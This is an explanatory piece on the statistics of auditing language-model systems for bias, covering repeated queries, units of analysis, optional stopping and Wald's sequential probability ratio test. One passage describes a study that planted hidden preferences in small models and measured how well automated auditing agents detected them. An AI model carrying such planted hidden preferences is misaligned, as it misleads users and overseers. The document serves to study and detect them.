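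The study also recommends using a pilot of about ten runs to estimate how many runs are needed to tell prompts apart. The estimate is four times the within-prompt variance divided by the between-prompt variance. For 250 different questions, a single run was enough. For five wordings of one gift question, the formula gave 56 runs, but the uncertainty range began at 19 and had no finite upper limit. The wordings' true averages differed so little that the data could not determine how many runs were needed.

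The first version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs, from 5 for exploratory work to 20 for rigorous work. A corrected version withdrew these recommendations because the analysis code had replaced the real answers with synthetic data. The pilot method has better support. On three datasets from other research teams, variances estimated from the first ten runs predicted the reliability of the averages to within 0.05 in 37 of 39 cases, although none of those datasets concerned brands. All five original studies came from Żatuchin's group, and he runs a company that sells a product based on the method.

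One result in the corrected version shows how little evidence of bias repeated queries can add. Google's Gemini named an average of 11.3 brands for male gift recipients and 12.9 for female ones, with 20 answers for each gender. But those 40 answers covered only four relationships: husband, boyfriend, wife and girlfriend. An exact test that shuffles two male and two female labels among four relationships has only six possible arrangements, so its two-sided p-value can't fall below 1/3, however many answers the auditor collects. The p-value for this result was 0.67.

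### Choosing the unit of analysis

The unit of analysis should match what the claim generalizes over, which may not be the prompt. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into about 1,000 sentences per task. Running these through 16 models, in three languages and with four prompt styles, produced 1.9 billion data points. With that many observations, almost any difference would be statistically significant, so they averaged all the scores for each entity before testing. A comparison between left-wing and right-wing politicians therefore rests on at most 984 values instead of 784 million.

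This makes the claims about groups of politicians or countries much more credible. It gives less support to their finding that larger models are more biased, because adding entities doesn't increase the number of models compared. *GYROval* makes the related point that rankings of models have to treat each model as one cluster. Similarly, a hiring audit that uses only ten names for each group can't easily separate a preference for the group from a preference for those names, even with thousands of résumés.

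Trivial wording changes can also produce differences that a large enough test will detect. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a small Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great. The answer was yes 87.0% of the time when the prompt used "RA" and 94.8% when it used "R.A.". That 7.8-point difference is more than twice the gap in the running example, and about 210 repeats of each version would detect it with 80% power. An auditor who repeated a single matched pair hundreds of times could likewise find a real difference that had nothing to do with the applicant's group.

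Their solution is to compare the suspect prompt with a family of prompts that the user considers equivalent. The auditor draws several prompts from the family, asks each one many times, and estimates how often the model answers yes to each. The test reports a difference only if the suspect prompt's rate differs from the nearest of these rates by more than a set amount. In their experiment, the test rarely flagged the dots in "R.A." but still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist".

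Sampling more prompts covers the family better, but it also raises the chance that one badly estimated rate lands near the suspect prompt's rate and hides a real difference, so each prompt needs many more repeats. Under the paper's formulas, guaranteeing a false positive rate of 10% took at least two million queries. The guarantee also assumes that the family's rates are spread evenly over an interval, which the paper's own data contradicted. Most bias audits would need fewer queries if they varied the wording across many scenarios, so that accidents of phrasing favor each group about equally often.

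### Correlated answers in a sequential test

A sequential test checks the results as they arrive and stops once the evidence is strong enough. Correlated answers make the evidence appear to build up faster than it does, so the test stops too soon.

An assistant that is fair on average could have ψ = 10% and ρ = 0.3 if 12 of every 100 scenarios lean strongly. In six of them, the assistant favors the A version on half of all repeats and never favors B. In the other six, it does the reverse. The remaining 88 rarely produce a discordant pair. If the auditor finishes all 20 repeats of one scenario before starting the next, and the first scenario leans toward A, the expected result is ten discordant pairs, all favoring A. If those pairs were independent, a fair system would produce a split that lopsided in only about one of every 500 audits. A test that assumes independence could therefore stop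 after 40 queries and report a bias based on one unusual résumé. In 47% of audits run this way, at least one of the first five scenarios would lean toward A or B.

The safest remedy is to treat each scenario as one observation. The auditor averages the repeats of each scenario into one score and updates the test only when a scenario is complete. If the scenarios are drawn independently, their scores are also independent, and the auditor can use the sequential methods in the following sections that accept averages as well as wins and losses.

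Alternatively, the auditor can shuffle the 2,000 pairs. The first 100 then come from about 64 different scenarios, and the design effect at that point is only about 1.3. It rises as repeats accumulate and reaches 6.7 by the end, whatever the order. Running every scenario once before repeating any keeps the first 100 pairs independent. This order also spreads the scenarios more evenly over time, which helps if the provider changes the model partway through.

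Randomization fully solves the problem only for claims about a fixed pool of scenarios. If the auditor picks a scenario at random from the pool for each new pair, with repeats allowed, every result is an independent draw whose expected value is the pool's average gap. The test is then valid for that pool, but not for applications outside it.

### When repeats add nothing

At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most likely next word, so in principle it gives the same answer every time. The correlation ρ is then 1, the design effect equals the number of repeats, and 20 repeats provide the same information as one. But in one of the outside datasets that Żatuchin analyzed, five models took the same tests ten times at temperature zero, and every combination of model and test showed some variation between runs. This variation was so small compared with the differences between tests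 that repeats would still have added almost no information.

Lowering the temperature to get cleaner data is therefore a poor way to save queries. Miller gives an example where a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At the normal temperature, the variance between questions is 1/12, and repeated queries can average away the remaining variance. At temperature zero, every question becomes a certain success or a certain failure, and the variance between questions triples to 1/4. Lowering the temperature can also shift the average, and the audit would no longer describe the system that applicants face.

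If the provider reveals the probabilities behind each answer, a single query gives the model's exact chance of saying yes, so the auditor doesn't need repeats to average out random variation. Elbouanani and colleagues scored their labels this way. The method works only if the model gives its decision immediately, without writing out its reasoning first.

Stored answers are harder to notice. Some services save a response and return it when the same prompt arrives again, so 20 apparent repeats may be 20 copies of one answer. Zhou and colleagues list this among the things that would invalidate their calculations, and they could not check for it. An auditor can ask for a short written explanation with each decision. At an ordinary temperature, explanations that match word for word suggest that the service is returning a stored answer. Analyzing the results by scenario still protects the error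 rate, because copies of an answer don't change a scenario's average, but the auditor pays for queries that add no information.

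## Why does checking results along the way cause false positives?

A standard test has a 5% false positive rate only if the auditor tests the results once, at a sample size fixed in advance. But queries cost money, so if the first 400 matched pairs already show a clear gap, running the remaining 470 may seem wasteful. A look is one inspection of the accumulated results at which the audit could stop, and optional stopping means using the results so far to decide whether to continue. An auditor who uses a standard test with optional stopping will report bias in fair systems more than 5% of the time, even if every pair is independent.

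### The running score of a fair system

In a fair system, each discordant pair is a coin toss. Score it +1 if it favors group A and −1 if it favors group B, and let S be the total after *n* discordant pairs. The running z-score is

z = S/√n,

and its square is the McNemar statistic. By chance alone, S typically grows in proportion to √n, so z stays at about the same typical size throughout the audit. At any single look in a large audit, it lies beyond 1.96 in one direction or the other about 5% of the time.

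However, z fluctuates between checks. In an audit of a fair system, z may pass 2.0 even if it would have ended at 0.5, and an auditor who stops the first time z crosses the significance threshold will report a bias. The false positives then include every fair audit in which z would have been past the threshold at the end, plus those in which it crossed earlier and would have fallen back.

Each look raises the false positive rate more when more new data has arrived since the last one. In the lecture notes *Early Stopping of Clinical Trials*, Zhang derives the correlation between the z-scores at two looks as √(n₁/n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes at the earlier and later looks. Looks at 860 and 870 pairs have a correlation of 0.994, so the second adds almost nothing. Looks at the halfway point and the end have a correlation of 0.71, and together they give a false positive rate of 8.3%.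 A University of Washington (2023) course on clinical trials gives the example of looks after 10 and 10,000 observations, which are almost independent, so the rate is close to 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.

An auditor who never has to stop is certain to get a false positive eventually. Suppose the auditor checks the result each time the sample has grown a hundredfold. By the same formula, successive z-scores then have a correlation of only 0.1, so each check is nearly a fresh 5% chance of a false positive.

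The law of the iterated logarithm implies that the z-score of a fair coin repeatedly climbs to roughly √(2 ln ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. That expression grows without limit, so z eventually passes 1.96, or any other fixed threshold, with probability one. The growth is extremely slow, and the expression reaches 1.96 at about 920 discordant pairs but 3 only at about 10³⁹. No real audit runs long enough to make a false positive nearly certain, but checking the results even a few times raises the false positive rate substantially.

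### The 1969 table

The statisticians Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the size of the effect in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969). The middle column below gives the classical figures for normally distributed data and equally spaced looks, with a threshold of 1.96 at every look. The last column gives the worst case, in which the looks are independent.

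| Looks | False positive rate, equally spaced looks | False positive rate, independent looks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 50 | 32.0% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 1,000 | 53.0% | almost 100% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Ludbrook (2003), in *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, reprints the 1969 false positive rate of 37.4% for 100 looks. Zhang's notes have 27.4%, which must be a misprint because they give 32.0% for 50 looks, and the rate can't fall as looks are added. The inflation occurs with other kinds of data too. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated trials that compared survival times and found a false positive rate of about 14% with five looks.

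An auditor who plans 870 matched pairs and tests for bias after every 87 has a false positive rate of about 19%. Suppose that 10 of every 100 audited systems have the 3-point gap and the other 90 are fair. With a single test at the end, the auditor would expect eight correct findings and four or five false ones. With ten tests, the auditor would expect about 17 false findings and at most 10 correct ones, so most reports of bias would be wrong.

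The false positive rate is lower for matched pairs with yes-or-no decisions, partly because the counts move in whole steps and an exact test cannot reach significance in the first five discordant pairs. Even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. If the auditor runs an exact test after every discordant pair, the false positive rate is 5.5% after 10 discordant pairs, 17.1% after 50 and 22.7% after 100, according to the 1969 paper. Code in a 2014 blog post by Statistics in Seattle, *Weekend at Bernoulli's*, closely reproduces these figures with 10,000 simulated runs.

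The standard McNemar test lacks that protection. A 4–0 split gives 4²/4 = 4, which is above the cutoff of 3.84, and a fair system produces a 4–0 split in either direction 12.5% of the time. An auditor who applies this test from the first pair therefore has a false positive rate above 5% after four discordant pairs.

### A fair audit that would have reported a bias

The decimals of *e* (2.71828…) look random, so they can simulate an audit of an unbiased system. Each digit represents one discordant pair, which favors group A if the digit is 5 to 9 and group B if it is 0 to 4. If 10% of matched pairs are discordant, the first 100 decimals represent about 1,000 pairs.

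| Discordant pairs so far | Favor A | Favor B | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.00 |
| 40 | 21 | 19 | 0.32 |
| 60 | 37 | 23 | 1.81 |
| **64** | **40** | **24** | **2.00** |
| 70 | 43 | 27 | 1.91 |
| 80 | 48 | 32 | 1.79 |
| 100 | 58 | 42 | 1.60 |

The score stays below 1.96 for the first 40 discordant pairs. Then a run of high digits pushes it up, and it crosses 1.96 at the 64th pair, with a p-value of 0.046. An auditor who checks after every discordant pair stops there, after about 640 matched pairs, and saves about 720 queries. The auditor reports that the assistant favors group A by 2.5 percentage points and that 62.5% of the discordant pairs favor group A. That share is close to the 65% for the truly biased assistant in the running example.

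The next digit would have taken the score back to 1.86. The score never reached 1.96 again, and after 1,000 matched pairs the p-value would have been 0.11. The result was significant at only one of the 100 points where the auditor could have stopped. An auditor who looked after every tenth discordant pair would have seen a maximum score of 1.91 and reported no significant result.

This sequence was chosen as the example because it crosses the significance threshold, which the first 100 decimals of π, read the same way, never do. But someone who saw only the 640 pairs and the p-value could not tell this audit from one planned at that size, so readers need to know the stopping rule as well as the result.

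### How optional stopping enters an audit

In 1940 the mathematician William Feller discussed the possibility that researchers studying extrasensory perception had got some of their striking card-guessing results by stopping their experiments when the results looked favorable. Auditors can do the same without intending to mislead.

One common form is to extend a run that just missed significance. Suppose the planned 870 pairs give a p-value of 0.07, and the auditor adds 435 more. If the auditor does this whenever the p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10, about one in five of the fair audits in that range become significant, and the overall false positive rate rises from 5% to about 6%. Doubling the sample after any non-significant result raises the rate to 8.3%. Ludbrook thinks it reasonable to recalculate the sample size after a near miss and continue, and reports the argument that the final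 test then needs no adjustment. That argument is wrong, although the error is small if the auditor extends only near misses, and only once. Ludbrook also describes researchers who keep adding a few more experiments until they reach significance or give up, and the rates in the table apply to them.

Stopping at the first striking result does more harm, because small samples easily produce striking results. About 40 matched pairs would typically include four discordant ones. If all four favored group A, an auditor who stopped there would report a 10-point gap, even though each discordant pair is equally likely to favor either group when there is no bias.

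Rerunning the whole audit until one session reports a bias causes even more false positives. Each new session discards the earlier data, so the looks are independent and the last column of the table applies. If each session has a 5% chance of falsely reporting bias in a fair system, the chance of at least one false report is 40% over ten sessions and 79% over 30.

When a language model conducts the audit, the chance of a false positive per session can be much higher than 5%. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted a preference for owls in one copy of a small language model and a preference for the soft drink Fanta in another. Automated auditing agents then questioned each copy in 30 separate sessions and tried to name the preference. Their most common wrong answer was a bias in favor of nuclear energy. It appeared in about 25% of each copy's sessions, and in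 about 60% of those sessions it was the agent's only conclusion. If sessions are independent, an auditor who flags a model for any bias reported in even one session would have about a 94% chance of flagging each copy for nuclear energy within ten sessions.

The instructions probably contributed. They told one of the agents, Petri, that the model had a hidden preference and asked it to identify that preference, which gave Petri a reason to name something. The nuclear preference may also be real. Both copies came from the same original model, and Talaei and colleagues acknowledge that a single positive session may reflect a harmless tendency. Running the same sessions on the original model would help distinguish a planted preference from one that was already there.

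Talaei and colleagues instead report the share of sessions that identify the planted preference. This is a better measure than a single positive session, but it is not enough alone. Petri named the planted preference in 37% of sessions for owls and 33% for Fanta, not far above the 25% for nuclear energy. With 30 sessions, the standard error of each share is about 8 or 9 points, so an auditor who did not know the answer could not reliably tell the planted preference from the spurious one. The shares rose to 70% and 100% only after the researchers trained a small add-on to imitate each biased model, which exaggerated its preference. That technique requires the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, which an outside auditor rarely has.

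### Searching over many patterns

An auditor can also produce false positives without checking early, by testing many patterns in one finished set of results. The Bonferroni correction adjusts for the number of hypotheses tested, but it works only if each p-value is valid. Optional stopping needs a different remedy because it involves testing the same hypothesis repeatedly as results come in, which makes the p-value invalid.

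Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measured how often this kind of search goes wrong. They looked for properties of test questions, such as length, that go with a higher error rate in a language model. Their procedure, JANUS, shuffles the yes-or-no labels for a property among the questions. The shuffled labels, called decoys, have no real connection to the errors, so they show how large a difference in error rate chance can produce. JANUS selects the properties whose differences are large compared with those of the decoys, then confirms a property only if fresh questions show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction.

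To count false reports, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors 50,000 times, so that no property had a real association with them. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, a standard correction that ranks the p-values and sets a threshold based on the number of tests. The table shows how often each method reported at least one pattern.

| Test set | Properties tested | JANUS: selected | JANUS: confirmed | Benjamini–Hochberg: selected | Benjamini–Hochberg: confirmed |
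|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled document questions | 10 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

JANUS did worst on LongBench v2 because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. The rate of false selections was 40% with 41 decoys and 10% with 1,000. If there are as many decoys as properties, the largest chance difference is about as likely to belong to a property as to a decoy, and a property that beats every decoy looks like a discovery. The standard method avoids this problem by calculating the chance distribution exactly.

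The check on fresh questions removed between 63% and 76% of the false selections. Fresh data can also correct for optional stopping earlier in an audit. An auditor who found a bias by rerunning sessions can treat it as a hypothesis and test it once on 870 new matched pairs. That final test has a 5% false positive rate whatever happened before, as long as the auditor fixes the sample size in advance and accepts the result.

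Strict checks on small samples also miss real patterns. In simulations with 115 to 160 questions, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference in error rates less than 10% of the time.

### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesian statisticians reject the idea that the stopping rule should affect the conclusion. A Bayesian auditor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible degree of bias, and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior. Let θ be the probability that a discordant pair favors group A. The probability of a particular sequence with 40 pairs for A and 24 for B is

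θ⁴⁰(1 − θ)²⁴.

A rule such as "stop at the first crossing" depends only on the results, so it does not change how this expression varies with θ. The posterior is therefore the same whether the auditor planned to stop at 64 discordant pairs or stopped there because the score looked good.

In a 1963 review of Armitage's book on sequential trials, the statistician Frank Anscombe wrote that "Sequential analysis is a hoax" and that experimenters should feel free to change their stopping rule midway. Armitage replied that he was not convinced that requiring researchers to turn their vague prior beliefs into numbers would help scientific communication. The exchange appears in a 2013 interview with Armitage, *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*.

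The Bayesian method avoids a false positive in the simulated audit. Suppose the auditor gives even odds to the assistant being exactly fair and to it being biased, with every value of θ equally likely if it is biased. The 40–24 split is only about 1.13 times as probable if the assistant is biased as if it is fair, so the probability of bias rises from 50% to 53%, and the auditor would not report a bias. If the prior matches the real population of systems, the posterior stays accurate under any stopping rule. Among audits that stop when the probability of bias reaches 95%, at least 95% will involve a biased system.

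That guarantee concerns the posterior under a stated prior, not the false positive rate. Suppose another auditor uses a prior that treats every value of θ as equally likely, which gives exact fairness a probability of zero. After a few dozen discordant pairs, this auditor's 95% interval for θ is almost the same as the ordinary confidence interval. Stopping as soon as the interval excludes ½ then amounts to stopping when z passes about 1.96, so for a fair system, ten looks again give a false positive rate of about 19%, and unlimited looks make a false report certain. This is consistent with the guarantee because false positives occur only for exactly fair systems, which the prior rules out.

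The two positions therefore address different questions, and an auditor may have to answer both. A client who shares the auditor's prior can act on the posterior, but the operator of a fair system has not agreed to that prior and will want to know how often the procedure flags fair systems as biased.

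## How does Wald's sequential test decide when to stop?

An auditor can check the results after every pair and still control the false positive rate, provided the stopping thresholds allow for all those checks. The statistician Abraham Wald found a way to set such thresholds in 1943, at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. His method, the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), was originally meant for testing military equipment, according to Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*. Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

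One of Wald's own applications was close to a bias audit. Mount's *Wald's graphical sequential inspection procedure* describes a chart from Wald's 1947 book for comparing two manufacturing processes. The inspector runs the processes in matched pairs and tests whether the pairs with different outcomes split evenly between the two processes.

### The running score

The test needs two specific hypotheses. For the hiring assistant, the null hypothesis is that 50% of discordant pairs favor group A, and the alternative is that 65% do, which corresponds to a 3-point gap when 10% of pairs are discordant. The auditor also chooses a one-sided false positive rate, here α = 2.5%, and a probability of missing the bias, here β = 20%.

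After each discordant pair, the auditor updates the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are under the alternative than under the null hypothesis. A pair that favors A multiplies it by 0.65/0.50 = 1.3, and a pair that favors B multiplies it by 0.35/0.50 = 0.7. Concordant pairs are equally probable under both hypotheses, so they leave it unchanged. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. Each pair favoring A adds 0.262 to a running score, and each pair favoring B subtracts 0.357. The score starts at zero, and the auditor continues until it reaches one of two boundaries:

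- upper boundary: log((1 − β)/α) = log(0.8/0.025) = 3.47. Stop and report a bias.
- lower boundary: log(β/(1 − α)) = log(0.2/0.975) = −1.58. Stop and report that the results favor no bias over a 3-point gap.

The simulated fair audit in the previous section, which used the decimals of *e* as discordant pairs, illustrates the procedure. The table lists the first five pairs and some later ones.

| Discordant pair | Favors | Change | Score |
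|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | +0.262 | 0.262 |
| 2 | B | −0.357 | −0.094 |
| 3 | A | +0.262 | 0.168 |
| 4 | B | −0.357 | −0.189 |
| 5 | A | +0.262 | 0.074 |
| 10 | B | −0.357 | −0.472 |
| 15 | A | +0.262 | −0.398 |
| 20 | A | +0.262 | −0.943 |
| 21 | B | −0.357 | −1.300 |
| **22** | **B** | **−0.357** | **−1.656** |

The score passes the lower boundary at the 22nd discordant pair, after about 220 matched pairs, and the auditor correctly stops without reporting a bias. Repeated use of a standard test on the same data produced a false finding at the 64th discordant pair. If the auditor had ignored the lower boundary and continued, the score at that point would have been 1.93, its highest value in the first 100 discordant pairs but still far below the upper boundary of 3.47.

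An even split lowers the score because the null hypothesis predicts an even split. The score stays level when about 57.6% of the discordant pairs favor A. The auditor can therefore draw the test as two parallel lines on a chart, with the number of discordant pairs along the bottom and the number favoring A up the side. After 50 discordant pairs, the count reaches the upper line if at least 35 favor A, and the auditor reports bias. If 26 or fewer favor A, the count has reached the lower line, and the audit ends without a report of bias. The auditor can report bias after as few as 14 discordant pairs if all of them favor A, and the audit can end without such a report after five if all of them favor B.

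### Why the boundaries limit the errors

U and L are the upper and lower boundaries expressed as likelihood ratios, before taking logarithms. In the example, U is 32 and L is about 0.205.

Consider every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary. Each is at least U times as probable under a 65% tilt as under a 50% tilt, because that is the condition for stopping there. Now add up the probabilities of all these sequences. Under the alternative, they sum to the chance of detecting a real bias, 1 − β. Under the null hypothesis, they sum to the false positive rate, α. Therefore

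1 − β ≥ U × α, or α ≤ (1 − β)/U.

The same argument at the lower boundary gives β ≤ L × (1 − α). If the score always landed exactly on a boundary, both inequalities would be equalities, and solving them for U and L gives Wald's formulas. The argument doesn't depend on the number of looks, so the inequalities hold even when the score is checked after every pair. It does require that the test eventually ends. Stein's lemma, cited by Coad (2020) in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, guarantees this because it shows that the probability that the test is still running falls exponentially with the number of observations.

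In practice the score usually jumps slightly past a boundary. This overshoot makes Wald's formulas only approximate. Fischer and Ramdas (2024) state in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* that the sum of the two error rates still cannot exceed α + β, but one of them can exceed its own target. The false positive rate is at most α/(1 − β), which is 3.1% in the example.

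The overshoot here can't be larger than one step, which narrows the range. An exercise in MIT's lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) uses a limit on the step size to derive a lower limit on each error rate. Together, the upper and lower limits give the hiring audit a false positive rate of 1.9% to 2.7% and a 14% to 20% chance of missing a 3-point gap.

An auditor who needs a strict guarantee can use 1/α and β as the likelihood-ratio boundaries, which are 3.69 and −1.61 on the log scale. Both error rates then stay within their targets. This takes about 43 more matched pairs on average if the gap is real and 10 more if it isn't. Fischer and Ramdas developed a correction that raises the score slightly at each step to use the part of the allowed error rate that overshoot leaves unused. In their simulations with normally distributed data, the corrected test kept both guarantees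 and needed fewer observations than Wald's approximate version. The possible gain is smaller with yes-or-no results because the steps are small.

These guarantees hold only for independent pairs, so they fail if the auditor counts repeats of one résumé as separate evidence.

### The expected length

The length of the audit now depends on chance, but Wald found a simple way to calculate its average. Let Z be the change in the score from one discordant pair and N the number of discordant pairs when the test stops. Wald's equation is

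average final score = average of N × average of Z.

This would be obvious if N were fixed, but it needs a proof here because N depends on the results. The proof adds up the average contribution of each step. Whether the auditor runs the tenth pair depends only on the first nine, so the tenth step, when it happens, still has the same average as Z. Each step therefore contributes the average of Z multiplied by the probability that the test gets that far, and those probabilities add up to the average of N.

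If the 3-point gap is real, the score rises by an average of 0.65 × 0.262 − 0.35 × 0.357 = 0.0457 per discordant pair. It ends at 3.47 in 80% of audits and at −1.58 in the other 20%, so the average final score is 2.456. Dividing 2.456 by 0.0457 gives an average of about 54 discordant pairs. If 10% of matched pairs are discordant, an audit needs about 537 matched pairs on average.

If the system is fair, the average step is −0.0472. The score ends at the lower boundary 97.5% of the time, its average final value is −1.458, and the test needs about 31 discordant pairs, or 309 matched pairs.

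The fixed-size audit needs 870 matched pairs whether or not the system is biased. The sequential test saves 38% of the queries when the bias is real and 64% when there is none. Audits of fair systems finish sooner mainly because the lower boundary is closer to zero than the upper one, since the auditor accepts a 20% risk of missing a bias but only a 2.5% risk of a false report. If 10 of every 100 audited systems have the 3-point gap and the rest are fair, the average audit takes about 330 matched pairs.

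These figures ignore overshoot. Allowing for its typical size raises them to roughly 580 pairs if the gap exists and 340 if it doesn't, but overshoot also makes the error rates a little lower than the auditor asked for.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that if another test, sequential or not, has error rates no higher than an SPRT's actual error rates, it needs at least as many observations on average, both when the null hypothesis is true and when the alternative is true. The MIT notes call this result unexpectedly strong. It means that such a test cannot finish sooner on average on biased systems by taking longer on fair ones, or the reverse.

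Coad gives a short proof that, without overshoot, the expected lengths from Wald's equation are the minimums for any test with the same error rates. An audit that uses the same kind of pairs at 10% discordance, with a 2.5% false positive rate and 80% power, must therefore average at least 537 matched pairs on assistants with the 3-point gap and at least 309 on fair ones.

The theorem concerns averages, so an individual audit may still run longer than the fixed-size design. It also covers only the two hypotheses the auditor wrote down. In the example, these are tilts of exactly 50% and 65%, and a real assistant is unlikely to have either.

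### Gaps between the two hypotheses

When the true gap lies between zero and 3 points, the score has no strong tendency to rise or fall. At a gap of about 1.5 points, the average step is zero, and the score moves randomly until it reaches a boundary. Wald's equation then reduces to zero equals zero and gives no answer. Another formula, which divides the average squared final score by the average squared step, gives 5.49/0.0936, or about 59 discordant pairs. Wald acknowledged that his original limits on the expected length were of little practical value in this region, and later improved them in *Some Improvements in Setting Limits for the Expected Number of Observations*.

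The table shows how the same test performs at several true gaps, with ψ at 10% and overshoot ignored.

| True gap | Discordant pairs favoring A | Chance of reporting a bias | Expected matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 309 |
| 1 point | 55% | 15% | 496 |
| 1.5 points | 57.6% | 31% | 587 |
| 2 points | 60% | 49% | 619 |
| 3 points | 65% | 80% | 537 |
| 5 points | 75% | 98% | 313 |

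The expected length peaks near 2 points but stays well below 870. Armitage notes that this is common in practice, but according to *Sequential probability ratio test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the expected length can exceed the fixed sample size at some intermediate values.

The length of individual audits varies widely. At a true gap of 1.5 points, roughly one audit in four would still be running after 870 matched pairs, and 3% to 4% after 2,000. The answer also matters least in these audits if the auditor chose 3 points as the smallest gap that would lead to action.

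A more practical problem is that the test depends on the tilt among discordant pairs, not directly on the gap. Suppose the assistant has a 3-point gap but gives different answers on 20% of pairs instead of 10%. Then only 57.5% of its discordant pairs favor A, and the test detects the bias about 31% of the time instead of the planned 80%. A wrong guess about ψ therefore hurts power as much here as in a fixed-size audit, though it doesn't affect the false positive rate.

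A lower-boundary result means only that the data fit a 50% split better than a 65% split. An assistant with a 1-point gap would produce the same result about 85% of the time.

### Stopping at a budget

The SPRT has no maximum length, but an auditor has a limited query budget. Cutting the test off at that limit changes its error rates, and the change depends on how the auditor treats audits that have not reached a decision.

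Suppose the auditor caps the test at 870 matched pairs. Roughly a fifth of audits would still be unfinished at that point if the 3-point gap were real, and about 7% if the system were fair. Counting every unfinished audit as "no finding" can only lower the false positive rate, but it reduces power to about 65%. Reporting a bias whenever the final score is above zero restores the power but raises the false positive rate to between 5% and 6%, more than twice the target.

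*The Sj-test against linear trend* (Shuhany, 1959) reports Wald's advice that a cutoff has little effect if it comes at two or three times the test's expected length. Shuhany checked this by counting every possible path of a test of 50% against 79%, with both error rates set at 5%. The expected length was about 14 comparisons under one hypothesis and 15 under the other. With a cutoff at 28 comparisons, and unfinished tests decided in favor of the more probable hypothesis, the error rates were 5.6% and 6.2%.

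For the hiring assistant, three times the expected length is about 1,600 matched pairs. By then, only about 3% of audits with a real 3-point gap would be unfinished. But the auditor has to be able to pay for 1,600 pairs, almost twice as many as in the fixed-size design, to save about 330 pairs on average.

If the budget is smaller, the auditor can build the limit into the test from the start. With a known maximum and simple yes-or-no data, the auditor can calculate the exact error rates for any pair of boundaries, as Shuhany did, and adjust the boundaries until the rates are right. The boundaries also don't have to be parallel. Anderson, in *A Modification of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, used straight lines whose distance apart changes as the test proceeds, and added a cutoff. In two worked cases, this considerably shortened the average test when the true value lay between the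 two hypotheses. Armitage judged that such closed designs are generally only slightly less efficient than the SPRT when one of the two original hypotheses is true, and more efficient when the true value lies between them.

Gary Lorden's 2-SPRT, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes, addresses the same problem by running two tests at once. The auditor picks a third value between the two hypotheses, say 57.6%. One test looks for evidence against 50% and the other for evidence against 65%, and both use 57.6% as the alternative. The auditor reports a bias if the evidence against 50% reaches its threshold first, and concludes that there is no 3-point gap if the evidence against 65% does. An assistant with a 1.5-point gap makes the ordinary SPRT run for a long time, but here it produces evidence against both values. With thresholds of 1/α and 1/β, the 2-SPRT always ends within about 230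 discordant pairs. When the error rates are small and the third value is well chosen, its longest expected length over all possible gaps is close to the minimum achievable.

### Testing in both directions

The test so far detects only favoritism toward group A. If the assistant favors group B, the score falls quickly and the auditor correctly reports no bias toward A but misses the bias toward B. Armitage describes a remedy that Milton Sobel and Wald published in 1949. The auditor runs a second SPRT on the same results with the roles reversed, so that pairs favoring B add 0.262 and pairs favoring A subtract 0.357.

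The auditor reports a bias as soon as either score reaches its upper boundary, and concludes that there is no 3-point gap in either direction once both have reached their lower boundaries. Each test has a false positive rate of about 2.5%, so the total is about 5%. Computing the second score requires no extra queries, but fair systems take longer to clear because results that lower one score raise the other. Waiting for both to reach their lower boundaries takes roughly 500 matched pairs on average instead of 309.

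### Mixtures over possible gaps

An auditor who has no good reason to single out 3 points can test against several gaps at once. According to a biography hosted by the University of St Andrews, Wald used "weight functions" for this purpose but did not completely solve the problem. The auditor calculates a likelihood ratio for each possible gap and takes a weighted average, called a mixture. The weights must be fixed in advance and add up to one.

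Suppose the auditor gives equal weight to gaps of 1, 3 and 5 points, which correspond to tilts of 55%, 65% and 75% at 10% discordance. After 100 discordant pairs that split 65 to 35, the three likelihood ratios are 12.3, 96.6 and 8.1. Their average is 39.0, just short of the 40 (1/α) needed to report bias at the 2.5% level. An auditor who had tested only for a 3-point gap could already have stopped.

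The threshold of 1/α is valid for a mixture because, when the system is fair, each likelihood ratio has an expected value of 1 at every stage, and so does their weighted average. A nonnegative quantity with this property has at most a 2.5% chance of reaching 40, however long the auditor continues. Because of the same property, the likelihood ratio can be read as a gambler's winnings from bets against the null hypothesis.

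An auditor who doesn't know the gap needs only modestly more evidence. With three equal weights, the mixture is always at least a third of the likelihood ratio for the true gap, so the auditor needs at most log 3, or 1.10, of additional evidence on the log scale. At a 3-point gap, where the average step is 0.0457, that is about 24 more discordant pairs, or 240 matched pairs. The mixture test can also eventually detect a 1-point gap, which the original SPRT would usually dismiss, though this would take on the order of 9,500 matched pairs. Including tilts below 50%, such as 35% and 45%, makes the test two-sided.

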